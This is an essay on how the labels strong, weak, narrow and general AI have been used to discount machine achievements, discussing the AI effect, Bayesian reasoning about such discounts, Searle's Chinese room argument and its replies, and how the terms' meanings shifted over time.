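# Strong and weak, narrow and general AI: how four labels were used to discount achievements

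## What it means to discount an AI achievement

Strong AI, weak AI, narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI) are labels that came into use between 1980 and the early 2000s. "Strong" and "weak" began as names for two claims about computers and minds, and many later writers used them for capable and limited machines. A narrow system does well in one specialised area, while a general one can solve many kinds of problems in many domains, usually judged against human ability. There is no universally accepted definition of AGI. People have also used all four labels to decide how much a machine's success should count.

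Theorem proving is a good example. In 2007 Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the first book on AGI, listed it among the specialised skills of "narrow AI", beside chess, medical diagnosis and driving. In May 2026 a model built by OpenAI disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane (OpenAI, 2026). In September OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that the company's software agents had settled a famous question about the motion of fluids. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026) quotes his statement that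 he did so "working with Claude", the company's language model.

A reader who cites the 2007 list to call these proofs narrow AI has moved the word "narrow" from a kind of program to a kind of task. This use of the list assumes that proving theorems is a narrow skill, whoever or whatever does it and however hard the theorem is. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that the programs of their day could verify theorems in particular sorts of logic, but that none was good at mathematical reasoning in general. The model that refuted Erdős is a different kind of program. OpenAI calls it a "general-purpose reasoning model" and says that nobody had trained it specifically for mathematics. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes it as a large language model, a neural network that learns mainly by predicting text, with training for general reasoning.

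The Riemann proof involved both kinds of program. Alpöge released it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The checkers do only this, in one sort of logic, and would have fitted the 2007 description of narrow AI, but Claude, which helped find the proof, would not have.

### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that whenever machines reach an ability that had seemed uniquely human, people redefine "real intelligence" to exclude it and dismiss the ability as mechanical. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports this view and gives two examples. People treated chess as a proxy for thinking until 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, and chess quickly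 came to matter less in discussions of intelligence. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, but the result drew little attention.

People discounted other abilities with less argument. Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems of AI research, but when software could do them reliably, people saw them as ordinary engineering. This can happen without anyone being defensive, because people stop finding a technology remarkable when it works every day.

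There is some experimental evidence for a more defensive motive. According to Stanford's business school, Benoît Monin and Erik Santoro had half of about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other half read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that people think machines lack, such as personality and morality. Monin and Santoro also call their finding the AI effect, but it differs slightly from discounting an achievement, because a person can come to value morality more without thinking any less of a machine's logic.

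### The form of a discount

To discount an achievement is to accept that a machine did something while denying that this is evidence about its intelligence or about progress towards general intelligence. Someone who finds a mistake in a proof is not discounting it, since that person denies that the machine did the thing at all. Spelled out, a discount runs like this, where T is the task:

1. A machine did T.
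2. T needs only weak or narrow AI.
3. So T is no evidence of strong or general AI.

Real examples are seldom this simple. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, written after OpenAI had released more than 300 mathematical results, the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) called the work "an achievement, full stop". He also noted that people had given the machines the problems and the history of human work on them, and he questioned the claim that superintelligence, meaning AI far above the best humans in nearly all domains, was close. This discount is mild, because one can doubt that superintelligence is close and still think that the proofs show a good deal about the intelligence of the system that found them.

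Discounts can be sound, and chess is the standard case. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) Hofstadter speculated that no program able to beat everyone would be purely a chess program. Such programs would be "programs of general intelligence", as apt as a person to get bored with the game and propose talking about poetry. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalled the passage when Deep Blue was in the news. Deep Blue beat the world champion and had no conversation to offer about poetry or anything else. Line 2 was therefore true of chess, and the machine itself had shown it. People who concluded that chess had been a poor test of general intelligence were learning from the result. (Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought the forecast far-fetched even in 1979, so not everybody had to wait for Deep Blue to find this out.)

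Even where line 2 is true, though, line 3 claims too much. If a narrow system can do T, then T does not prove that a system is general, but it may still make generality more likely. Write G for "this system is general". By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, learning that the system did T multiplies the odds on G by

P(T | G) / P(T | not G),

which is the chance that a general system would do T divided by the chance that a narrow one would. A complete discount is right only when this ratio is about 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that a general system would manage T nine times in ten and a narrow one three times in ten. The ratio is 3, and odds of 1 to 10 on generality become 3 to 10. Narrow AI can do the task, as line 2 has it, and the success is evidence all the same.

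The lower half of the ratio depends heavily on how the system was made. Engineers built Deep Blue to play chess, so we would expect it to play well whether or not it had any general ability, and its victory barely changes the odds that it did. Nobody built OpenAI's model specifically for the geometry of points in the plane. It is much harder to see how a system with only one specialised skill would have produced the proof, particularly as the proof draws on algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. OpenAI did try the model on a collection of Erdős problems, which makes one success less surprising and lowers the ratio slightly. The same achievement can therefore be strong evidence of generality in one system and no evidence in another, depending on facts that a list of "narrow tasks" leaves out.

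### Insulation

An opinion is insulated when the person holding it would let no result count against it, and repeated discounts can have this effect. For example, someone may believe that no machine is generally intelligent and call each task "narrow" as soon as a machine performs it. Each of these judgments may look reasonable, but together they guarantee that the belief will survive whatever machines do, so its survival is no evidence that it is true. A quip attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet, makes fun of this habit, and would make success in AI impossible if it were taken as a definition.

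An opinion insulated from test results can still be true, and its holder may have arguments for insulating it. A philosopher may argue, for example, that no behaviour could show that a machine has a mind. Test results can't refute that position, so critics have to challenge the reasoning behind it. But it is misleading to present an insulated opinion as a conclusion drawn from the evidence, as though machines had been tested and had failed. An enthusiast who explains every failure by saying that the next model hasn't arrived yet also holds an opinion that no result could change.

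### Four questions to put to a label

No single discount shows whether its author is learning from a result or protecting a view from it. Four questions help to tell:

1. Did anyone state the criterion before the success?
2. Can anyone check whether a system meets it?
3. Would humans pass it?
4. Does the label help anyone to predict what the system will fail at?

A standard that appears only after a machine has met the old one may exist to discount the machine's achievement. After the Riemann proof, De Toffoli and Duede stressed in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians have traditionally wanted proofs that people can grasp and share, and suggested that the flood of machine-checked proofs might lead them "to articulate a new ideal". Their complaint applies to Alpöge's proof, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. The substance of their standard is older than the proof.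 The mathematician Bill Thurston, who died in 2012, said that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis (2026) used this remark as an epigraph to *The fall of the theorem economy* in April 2026, before any of that year's proofs described above. The proposal to build understanding into the ideal of proof itself looks newer. It is also a standard for mathematics, so anyone who uses it to argue against the machine's intelligence needs a further argument.

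Hofstadter is a harder case because he both described the AI effect and discounted Deep Blue. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes his verdict that it "plays very good chess—so what?" He discounted the machine because it taught nothing about how people play, a criterion he had long held, having wanted AI to explain human thought since his earliest days in the field. But he had also predicted in print that unbeatable chess would require general intelligence, and he was wrong. A criterion adopted late can be correct, as chess showed, but anyone who adopts one should say that the earlier criterion was wrong.

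Mathematics sets a high standard for checking. A blog post of 12 November 2026 laid down four conditions for accepting a proof in Lean, eight days before Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library went through the conditions in about a day. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the 17 million lines of code. Two independent tools had confirmed that the final theorem matched the vetted statement. Several checking programs, some written by outside parties and in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. A sceptic and an enthusiast who had agreed on the conditions on 12 November would have had to reach the same verdict on the 21st.

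No comparable test exists for "general intelligence". In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and proposes borrowing some from psychologists who study babies and animals. One cautionary example is a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from the people around it. The lack of a test also has commercial consequences. Under an October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, a panel of experts must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI, and Scientific American asks how the panel is supposed to decide.

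Humans are an awkward standard for judging machines because they would fail many of the tests that people set for machines. Scientific American jokes that after their victories Deep Blue and its successors still had to solve doctoral-level mathematics, write prizewinning fiction and make fortunes on the stock market, "because, of course, that's what it means to be human". Pennachin and Goertzel conceded in 2007 that human intelligence is "not all that general", because most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. Frank's remark about the mathematical results runs into a similar difficulty if someone uses it to discount those results, because human mathematicians also usually get their problems and the earlier work from other people. Some mathematicians also pose new problems worth solving, and a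 critic could fairly make that the test if they accept that many good mathematicians would do poorly on it.

Prediction is where a label earns its keep. Anyone who called Deep Blue narrow could have forecast that it would be useless at translation or medical diagnosis, and would have been right. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec discounted machine skill at checkers and intelligence tests in a way that told people where to look for failure: he observed that it was far harder to give computers the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Compare the complaint that a language model only produces text that looks like reasoning. It may be true, and Quanta Magazine notes that the answer bears on what people can trust AI to do and how closely they need to supervise it. But it bears on those things only if imitation and reasoning come apart somewhere, on tasks that the critic can name before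 the model attempts them. If they never come apart, the complaint has no consequences for performance, and the critic is making a claim about minds, which is roughly where the history of these labels begins:

- **1980:** "strong AI" and "weak AI".
- **1997:** the first known use of "artificial general intelligence".
- **By 2002:** "narrow AI".
- **2002 to 2007:** "artificial general intelligence" spreads among researchers.

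## Searle's distinction between strong and weak AI

The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, gave the names "strong AI" and "weak AI" to two opinions about what computers can contribute to the study of the mind. According to weak AI, which he also called "cautious" AI, the computer's main value in studying the mind is that it "gives us a very powerful tool", for example by letting researchers state and test their hypotheses more precisely. Strong AI consists of two bolder claims:

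1. A computer with the right program "really is a mind". It literally understands things and has other cognitive states.
2. The program explains human cognition. Psychologists don't just use it to test their explanations, because the program is itself the explanation.

Searle had no objection to weak AI, and two years later he declared himself enthusiastic about its prospects.

Since strong and weak AI in Searle's sense are opinions, no machine could be an example of either, so Deep Blue could not have been a "weak AI". It wasn't much of a success for weak AI either, if Hofstadter was right that it taught nothing about how people play chess. Strong AI's second claim makes it a theory about people as well as machines. A computer that had a mind but worked quite differently from a human being would confirm the first claim but not the second.

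### Schank's restaurant stories

Searle took his main example from Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, who wrote programs that answered questions about stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Any reader asked whether he ate it will answer no, although this isn't stated in the story. In a second story the man is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves a large tip, and readers will answer that he ate it. Schank's programs could give the same answers because they contained a "script", a stock of information about what usually happens in restaurants.

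Enthusiasts concluded that such a machine understood the story and that its program explained how people understand stories. Searle added in a note that he was not attributing these claims to Schank. Schank defined understanding in a fairly technical way. According to David Cole's *The Chinese Room Argument* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant that his program could "create a linked causal chain of conceptualizations" to represent a story's events. Someone could accept that a program does this and still doubt that it knows what a hamburger is. But Searle did cite two founders of AI research, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written in 1963 that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as in human beings.

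Searle meant his argument to cover any simulation of human thinking on a digital computer, however good the program. It does not depend on the details of Schank's programs.

### The Chinese room

Searle proposed to test strong AI by imagining that his own mind worked as the theory says all minds work. The thought experiment goes like this:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing.
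2. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He can follow the rules by looking only at the shapes of the symbols.
3. They give him a third batch and more rules, which tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back.
4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules "the program", and what he hands back "answers to the questions".
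5. In time he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.

The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. His answers are equally good in both languages, but he understands the English stories and doesn't understand a word of the Chinese ones. A computer running the Chinese program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concludes that it understands nothing either.

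Cole sets the argument out as two premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

This works only if Searle is the system that runs the program, and much of the later dispute is about whether he is. In 1984 he published a more general version, which uses the words "syntax", for the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and "semantics", for their meaning:

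1. Programs are purely syntactic.
2. Human minds have semantic contents.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

The Chinese room is there to support the third premise.

Searle says the computer lacks intentionality, which Dennett and Haugeland (1987) define in *Intentionality* as "aboutness". Unlike an iceberg, a belief about icebergs has this property. The term has little to do with intending to do something. On Searle's view, a computer's symbols are about something only because the people who program and use it take them that way. For example, a computer may print "4" when someone types "2 plus 2", but it doesn't understand that "4" means four.

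Searle admitted that his case against the second claim of strong AI was weaker. The Chinese room is meant to show that running a program is not enough for understanding, but people might still run such a program, along with whatever else they do, when they understand English. Searle wrote of the proposal that understanding English is just more symbol manipulation, "I have not demonstrated that this claim is false." He found the proposal incredible and thought nobody had given the slightest reason to believe it.

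### Perfect answers by stipulation

In the fifth step of the thought experiment, Searle stipulates that the answers are perfect. No program of 1980 could have carried on a conversation in Chinese, and Schank's could manage only a few questions about restaurants. According to Cole, Robert Damper complained as late as 2001 that a program this good was so far off "as to amount to science fiction". But the stipulation favours the machine, because Searle grants his opponents the best performance they could hope for and still denies that it would support their case.

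Progress since then therefore doesn't count against Searle's argument. He had already granted in 1980 that a computer could pass the Turing test, as GPT-4.5 did in 2025. Rapaport (2025) notes in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* that some people accept that language models have passed the test but still deny that they are intelligent, which is consistent with the Chinese room argument. These people need not have changed their view of intelligence when the models passed.

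Searle accepted that a machine could reproduce more than human conversation without having a mind. In 1982 he debated the philosopher Daniel Dennett in the letters pages of The New York Review of Books. Dennett reported that Searle had conceded, in conversation, that a computer made of beer cans could in principle control a human body in all its activities. Searle repeated the concession in print, writing that a robot run by beer cans could simulate human behaviour exactly and have no mental states. He saw nothing odd in this, since a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed on different principles.

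It follows that no level of performance can move a system from weak to strong, and that the two words never marked the bottom and top of a scale. Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he wrote that a computer's understanding "is zero" rather than partial, and this applied equally to the restaurant program and to a system that spoke perfect Chinese.

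Searle also made clear that a machine without understanding can have real abilities. A system could have "human capacities in some realm without having any intentionality at all", and his example was a desk adding machine. Another of his arguments concerns whether machines understand, not whether their achievements are real, though people often use it to belittle what machines do. He argued that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, so there is no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. Dennett answered that a computer in charge of an oil refinery doesn't simulate controlling the refinery but really controls it. Similarly, if a machine prints a correct proof, the theorem is proved, whether or not anything in the machine understood it.

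An argument that uses Searle's terms to discount an achievement includes the premise that the task "needs only weak AI". If this means that a program could do the task without a mind, Searle accepts it for every task, from adding two numbers to a lifetime of perfect conversation. The premise can't separate easy tasks from hard ones, so it gives no reason to think that the task was easy or that the machine that did it is far from general intelligence.

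### Whether the man is the system

Searle presented the Chinese room to AI researchers before he published it, and he sorted their replies by university. Defenders of the systems reply, which came from Berkeley, agree that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese. But they argue that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system does understand Chinese.

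Searle answered by imagining that the man memorises everything, does all the calculations in his head and even works outdoors. He still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that the system doesn't understand any either, since every part of it is now inside the man.

John McCarthy, another founder of AI research, drafted a reply in April 1980, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*. He called the man Mr. Hyde and the process that the man carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. McCarthy wrote that everyone will agree that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but that Jekyll does if he meets certain other conditions for understanding. Cole has made a similar point by imagining a fuller conversation. Suppose that someone outside asks, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will not be Searle's, and they will not reflect his memories or opinions.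 If anyone understands the questions, it is somebody other than Searle, so his ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that nobody understands them.

These rejoinders attack a principle on which Searle's answer depends, that nothing inside a person can understand what the person doesn't. The philosopher Jack Copeland has argued against it that parts of our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve one on paper. Dennett made the point about levels in his 1982 letter. A person enjoys a pizza, and he thought it futile to search inside the person for the part that does the enjoying. He thought it just as mistaken to deny that a whole system understands Chinese because none of its parts does.

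Searle replied that he had never denied the difference between levels, and objected that the system has no more means than the man of attaching meanings to the symbols. He may be right, but the thought experiment was supposed to persuade us that symbol manipulation can't produce meaning, and here he assumes this to rule out understanding in the system. His critics' argument is also incomplete. Searle complained that they credit the system with understanding only because it gives the right answers, when the question was whether right answers are enough. The thought experiment shows that someone can carry out a program without understanding what it is about, but it leaves open whether carrying out the program could create understanding that isn't that person's.

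Searle also argued that the systems reply would attribute minds to too many things. At some level of description a stomach processes information, and McCarthy had written that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle argued that a theory that attributes minds to thermostats and livers can't explain what is special about minds. This is a fair objection to McCarthy's remark, but a weaker one against a view that attributes minds only to systems capable of unrestricted conversation.

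### The robot that loses its mind

The robot reply, from Yale, is that a computer shut in a room may not be able to know what a hamburger is, but a computer in a robot with a camera and arms could learn by dealing with the world, as people learn about hamburgers by seeing and eating them. Searle answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. The man would handle them by the same kind of rules, without knowing that some came from a camera or that others moved the robot's legs. Searle added that his opponents had conceded a point by requiring causal connections with the world as well as a program. The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted this but still thought Searle was wrong about robots. He argued that a little man passing symbols around may be the wrong kind of connection between a word and a hamburger, but that it doesn't follow that every connection would be wrong.

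Other researchers suggested simulating the brain, synapse by synapse. In response, Searle imagined the man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes whose connections stood for the synapses. He argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

The combination reply combines the previous replies. It describes a robot with a computer in its skull that simulates every synapse of a human brain, and whose behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. Its proponents argued that the whole system surely has intentionality. Searle "entirely" agreed that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to think so, "as long as we knew nothing more about it". The behaviour alone would persuade us, so the simulated synapses would be irrelevant. But if we then learned that a man inside was producing all of the behaviour by matching meaningless symbols according to rules,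 Searle wrote, we would stop attributing intentionality to the robot and regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy".

So behaviour is evidence of a mind for Searle after all, until we find out about the program. The odds from Bayes' rule make this clearer. Write M for "the robot has a mind", B for its humanlike behaviour and K for the fact that a formal program fully accounts for that behaviour. Before we know K, B favours M strongly, because we know of few ways to get such behaviour without a mind. Once we know K, the ratio that matters is

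P(B | M, K) / P(B | not M, K) = 1,

since the program would produce the same behaviour whether or not there was a mind as well. The behaviour has stopped being evidence. That is a respectable piece of reasoning, and it resembles what people learned about chess from Deep Blue.

But a ratio of 1 only returns the odds to what they were before anyone watched the robot, not to zero. To get from "no evidence of a mind" to "no mind", Searle needs his premise that programs can't produce meaning, so the Chinese room argument must already have succeeded. Another difficulty is that neurons presumably account for human behaviour as fully as a program accounts for the robot's. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that because a brain works by adjusting concentrations of chemicals that are themselves meaningless, Searle's reasoning would imply that brains can't understand anything either. Searle would answer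 that we already know brains produce minds. He thought it natural to credit apes and dogs with minds partly because they behave coherently and partly because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours. On this account, the robot behaves more coherently than any dog but is denied a mind because of what people have found inside it and what they believe such things can do.

The other-minds reply, also from Yale, is that we know only from their behaviour that other people understand Chinese, so if a computer behaves as well, we should credit it with understanding too. Searle answered briefly that the question was what he attributes to other people when he says they have minds, not how he knows they have them. What he attributes couldn't be mere computation, since computation can occur without any understanding. He said that to doubt other people's minds for the sake of argument was to "feign anesthesia".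 Cole suggests that this answer may be too short. If beings from another planet spoke fluent English, we would have to decide whether they understood it, and presupposing that humans have minds would not tell us how.

### What would be left to test

The last reply, also from Berkeley, is called "many mansions". According to this reply, even if Searle is right that minds require some special causal process that programs lack, engineers will one day build devices that have it, and those devices will be artificial intelligence.

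Searle had no objection to this as a forecast, but he complained that it rescued strong AI by redefining it as "whatever artificially produces and explains cognition". Strong AI had originally made a precise claim, that mental processes are computations on formally defined symbols. If supporters gave that up, he wrote, "there is no longer a testable hypothesis" for his objections to apply to. If "strong AI" means whatever eventually works, no failure can count against it, just as no model's failure can refute an enthusiast who always expects the next one to succeed.

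The reply doesn't conflict with Searle's argument, though, if its proponents only mean that people may one day make a thinking machine. Searle thought it obvious that a machine could think, because we are such machines. He accepted that an artefact with neurons sufficiently like ours could think, and that perhaps one with a different chemistry could as well. But he denied that anything could think solely because it ran the right program. An artificial brain with a mind of its own would therefore be consistent with his view, and it would not make strong AI true.

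Searle's own position does not meet the demand for something testable. He compared asking which materials can support a mind to asking whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry other than that of chlorophyll. A chemist can check whether photosynthesis has taken place by looking for sugar, and Dennett asked in 1982 what the corresponding check would be for the brain's power to produce a mind. If that power is physical, it must have physical effects, and Searle had already conceded that they need not show up in behaviour. Searle answered that consciousness is a real feature of the brain, much as liquidity is a real feature of water, and is no more mysterious. This explains how a mind could be physical, but not how to find out whether a Martian or a piece of silicon has one.

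Some defenders of AI offered a version of strong AI that is testable but not trivial. Cole reports that in 2002 Simon and Eisenstadt distinguished "logical strong AI", the thesis that any program which passes the Turing test must understand, from "empirical strong AI", the thesis that a computer can be programmed to satisfy the ordinary criteria of understanding. They agreed that Searle had refuted the first and thought the evidence for the second overwhelming. Searle could hardly object that the second thesis is untestable, but he could reply that satisfying the criteria is not the same as understanding.

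### Searle's distinction and the four questions

Searle stated his criterion before language models learned to converse, and he defined it so that no conversational ability could meet it. He therefore can't be accused of making it stricter in response to their success. Hofstadter, by contrast, had to revise his view of chess after Deep Blue.

Nobody can check by observation whether a system meets Searle's standard for strong AI. In the 1990s Searle cast doubt on whether we can even look inside a system and tell if it runs a program. He argued that one can assign a computational interpretation to anything, including the molecules in the paint on a wall. His critics replied that a wall is not a computer, since it would not go through the right steps if someone gave it a different input. They seem to be right. But even if we can establish that a machine runs a program, this shows that it lacks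 a mind only if Searle's Chinese room argument is sound.

Searle assumed that humans have minds, without applying the test to them, just as physicists assume that physical objects exist. The psychologist Steven Pinker has answered with a science-fiction story in which aliens can't believe that humans think, once they discover that our heads are full of meat. The aliens reason much as Searle does about the robot, denying that it thinks because they find the wrong sort of material inside.

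Searle's distinction gives no basis for predicting that a system will fail at a task. The man in the room answers as well as a native speaker, and the beer-can robot does whatever a person does. The distinction therefore doesn't support the claim that a system will be hopeless at medicine or law because it is "only weak AI".

Searle thus deliberately made a claim that behaviour can't test, and he explained why. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Larry Hauser quotes Hofstadter as calling the paper a "religious diatribe against AI, masquerading as a serious scientific argument". That seems unfair to a paper with explicit premises, which the journal printed with 27 commentaries and Searle's replies. Dennett later accused Searle of presenting the same thought experiment over and over without answering his critics in detail. That would be a failing in Searle,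 but behavioural tests can't settle his claim because of the question he chose. It is worth asking whether a machine that behaves exactly like a person also feels thirsty, or means what it says, even if no performance could settle it. The lack of a behavioural test becomes a fault only when someone uses the distinction to judge what machines can do, as many people did once "strong AI" had come to mean human-level ability.

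## How strong and weak AI came to mean capable and limited

Many people who call a program "weak AI" today mean that it can do only a few things. For Searle, weak AI was a view about how computers help people study the mind. Since then, the terms have become names for kinds of machine, and "weak" has come to mean "limited". Some writers made only one of these changes, and Searle's sense never went out of use.

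### Weak AI as an ambitious claim

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig redefined both terms in *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter in the second edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2003). Their weak AI is the hypothesis that machines could "act as if they were intelligent". Their strong AI adds that machines that do so are "actually thinking (as opposed to simulating thinking)". Both terms still name opinions, but their weak AI differs from Searle's. If computers never managed to act intelligently but did help psychologists test their theories, Searle's weak AI would be true and the textbook's would be false.

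Weak AI in the textbook's sense had determined opponents. The philosopher Sayre wrote in 1993 that AI research of the usual computational kind had "not even a ghost of a chance" of lasting results. Russell and Norvig pointed to what computers could already do, though none could yet hold an open-ended conversation. In 19 of 20 studies examined by Paul Meehl, simple statistical methods did better than experts at predicting such things as whether a student would succeed or a criminal would reoffend. A program that had graded millions of essays for the GMAT, an entrance exam for business schools, agreed with human graders 97% of the time, about as often as two human graders agree with each other.

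Every success of this kind was evidence for the weak AI hypothesis. Someone who now dismisses the essay grader as "only weak AI" is using the name of a hypothesis that the grader helped to confirm.

Russell and Norvig had little interest in the strong hypothesis, and wrote that most AI researchers "don't care" about it as long as their programs work. They compared artificial minds with other artificial things. Chemists accept artificial urea as urea because it has the right physical properties. But as Dennett had pointed out, an artificial Château Latour would not be Château Latour, even if it were chemically identical, because it would not have been made in the right place and in the right way. Russell and Norvig thought that no convention yet settles whether an artificial mind is more like the urea or the wine. The answer may matter little for other purposes, just as the imitation wine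 would taste as good as the original.

Philosophers often use the words in roughly the textbook's way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* describes weak AI as the view that machines act intelligently or will do so, and strong AI as the view that these actions can be real intelligence. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book on the philosophy of language and AI, attributes a similar distinction to Searle, with weak AI as the project of building machines that appear to think. This omits Searle's description of weak AI as a tool for psychologists, though it is a natural way to remember a paper about a room that appears to understand Chinese.

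*Conscious AI* (2021) borrows a definition from the philosophers Bringsjord and Govindarajulu in which a weak AI is a machine that appears to have "the full range of human cognitive abilities" but has no mind. So "strong" and "weak" could become names for machines without "weak" meaning limited.

### Kurzweil's usage and Goertzel's objections

Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for machines of roughly human ability in about 2002, as Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, an undated essay from after 2010. In this performance sense, a machine is strong because of what it can do, whether or not it has a mind. Kurzweil may not have felt much need to separate ability from having a mind. He rejected Searle's argument, and anyone who thinks a machine with human abilities would have a mind will apply "strong AI" to the same machines in both senses. Readers who agree with Searle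 can't do this, because they think a computer might match a person at everything and still not be a mind.

Goertzel and Pennachin were looking for a title for their book at the time, and had two objections to "strong AI". The first was that its opposite, "weak AI", seemed "needlessly insulting" to the people who had built the existing systems. Goertzel added that it insulted the systems too, because Deep Blue is "a rather strong chess player". People ordinarily call someone who plays chess well "strong", and Deep Blue played better than anyone alive but could do nothing else. Because "strong" suggests a high level of skill, it is a poor name for a wide range of skills. Kurzweil avoided "weak" by contrasting "strong AI" with "narrow AI", but Goertzel and Pennachin didn't like that pairing either.

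Their second objection was that philosophers were already using the phrase. Goertzel wrongly describes strong AI as Searle's hypothesis that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume it has one. Searle named the hypothesis to attack it, and he wrote that strong AI "is not about machines but about programs", whereas Goertzel's version is about behaviour.

A supporter of strong AI in Searle's sense attributes a mind to a computer because of the program it runs, whatever its behaviour. A puppet with a hidden operator behaves as if it has a mind, but the supporter needn't attribute one to it, because no program in the puppet produces the behaviour. The same supporter would say that a computer running the right program had a mind even if its screen were unplugged and it showed no behaviour at all. Goertzel's summary is closer to Russell and Norvig's strong hypothesis, which does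 begin with machines that act intelligently. His objection still holds despite the mistake, because "strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy on either account. If anything, the mistake supports his objection, because it shows how easily even someone who was careful about the phrase could misreport it.

### Weak as another word for narrow

Some academic writers credited the newer meaning to Searle. *Scientists in silico?* (2017) says he divided AI into "strong" (general-purpose) and "weak", and describes a weak AI as a program with "a specific, reduced remit", such as sorting pictures into cars, flowers and cats. The same passage quotes Searle's actual definition of strong AI, which contains nothing about being general-purpose. It illustrates the difference with a strong AI that sorts the pictures while wondering how much the car costs. But wondering about prices is both a sign of a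 mind and a task outside the picture-sorter's remit, so the example can't show which of the two makes a system strong.

The Open University's *Weak artificial intelligence* makes the same shift less explicitly. It quotes Searle on the computer as a powerful tool for studying the mind, then describes weak AI as practical engineering that aims at "recognisable, if limited, intelligent behaviour". The shift is understandable. Searle had called weak AI "cautious", and the useful programs people had built were limited, so a fair description of those programs became part of the definition.

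Computer science notes from Simon Fraser University (2019) define strong and weak AI by ability, without reference to the mind. A strong AI can do "everything a human can do", and a weak AI can do something as well as a human or better. These definitions are clear, but they make the weak category very broad. It includes a pocket calculator, and it would also include a machine that could do everything a person can do except tie shoelaces. Someone using these definitions could keep calling machines weak after almost any amount of progress.

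Public glossaries now treat "weak" and "narrow" as synonyms. The International Organization for Standardization's *What is artificial intelligence (AI)?*, online in June 2026, does so and equates strong AI with AGI. It also assures readers that "Weak AI is anything but weak", evidently in response to the awkwardness that had bothered Goertzel. IBM's *Understanding the different types of artificial intelligence* also uses "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI, and calls it "the only type of AI that exists today".

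An older explainer, IBM's *What is strong AI?* (2021), combines both senses. After an account of the Chinese room, it describes weak AI as able to answer questions or play chess, "but not both". Strong AI can perform a variety of functions and in time develops "a human-like consciousness instead of simulating it, like weak AI". These descriptions conflict, because weak AI has only one skill but also simulates human consciousness, which would surely take more than one. A language model of 2026 can both answer questions and play chess, so it is too capable to count as weak AI, but it would have to be conscious to count as strong AI. IBM's scheme therefore leaves out capable machines without minds, which are what Searle's thought experiment describes.

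Scholars who write about terminology run into the same difficulty. *The Language Labyrinth* (2023), a critique of the words people use about AI, equates strong AI with AGI and includes consciousness, intentions and "maybe even emotions" in the goal of AGI. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) stays close to Searle's definitions and warns that the ambiguous terms of its field often lead to misunderstandings "even among experts".

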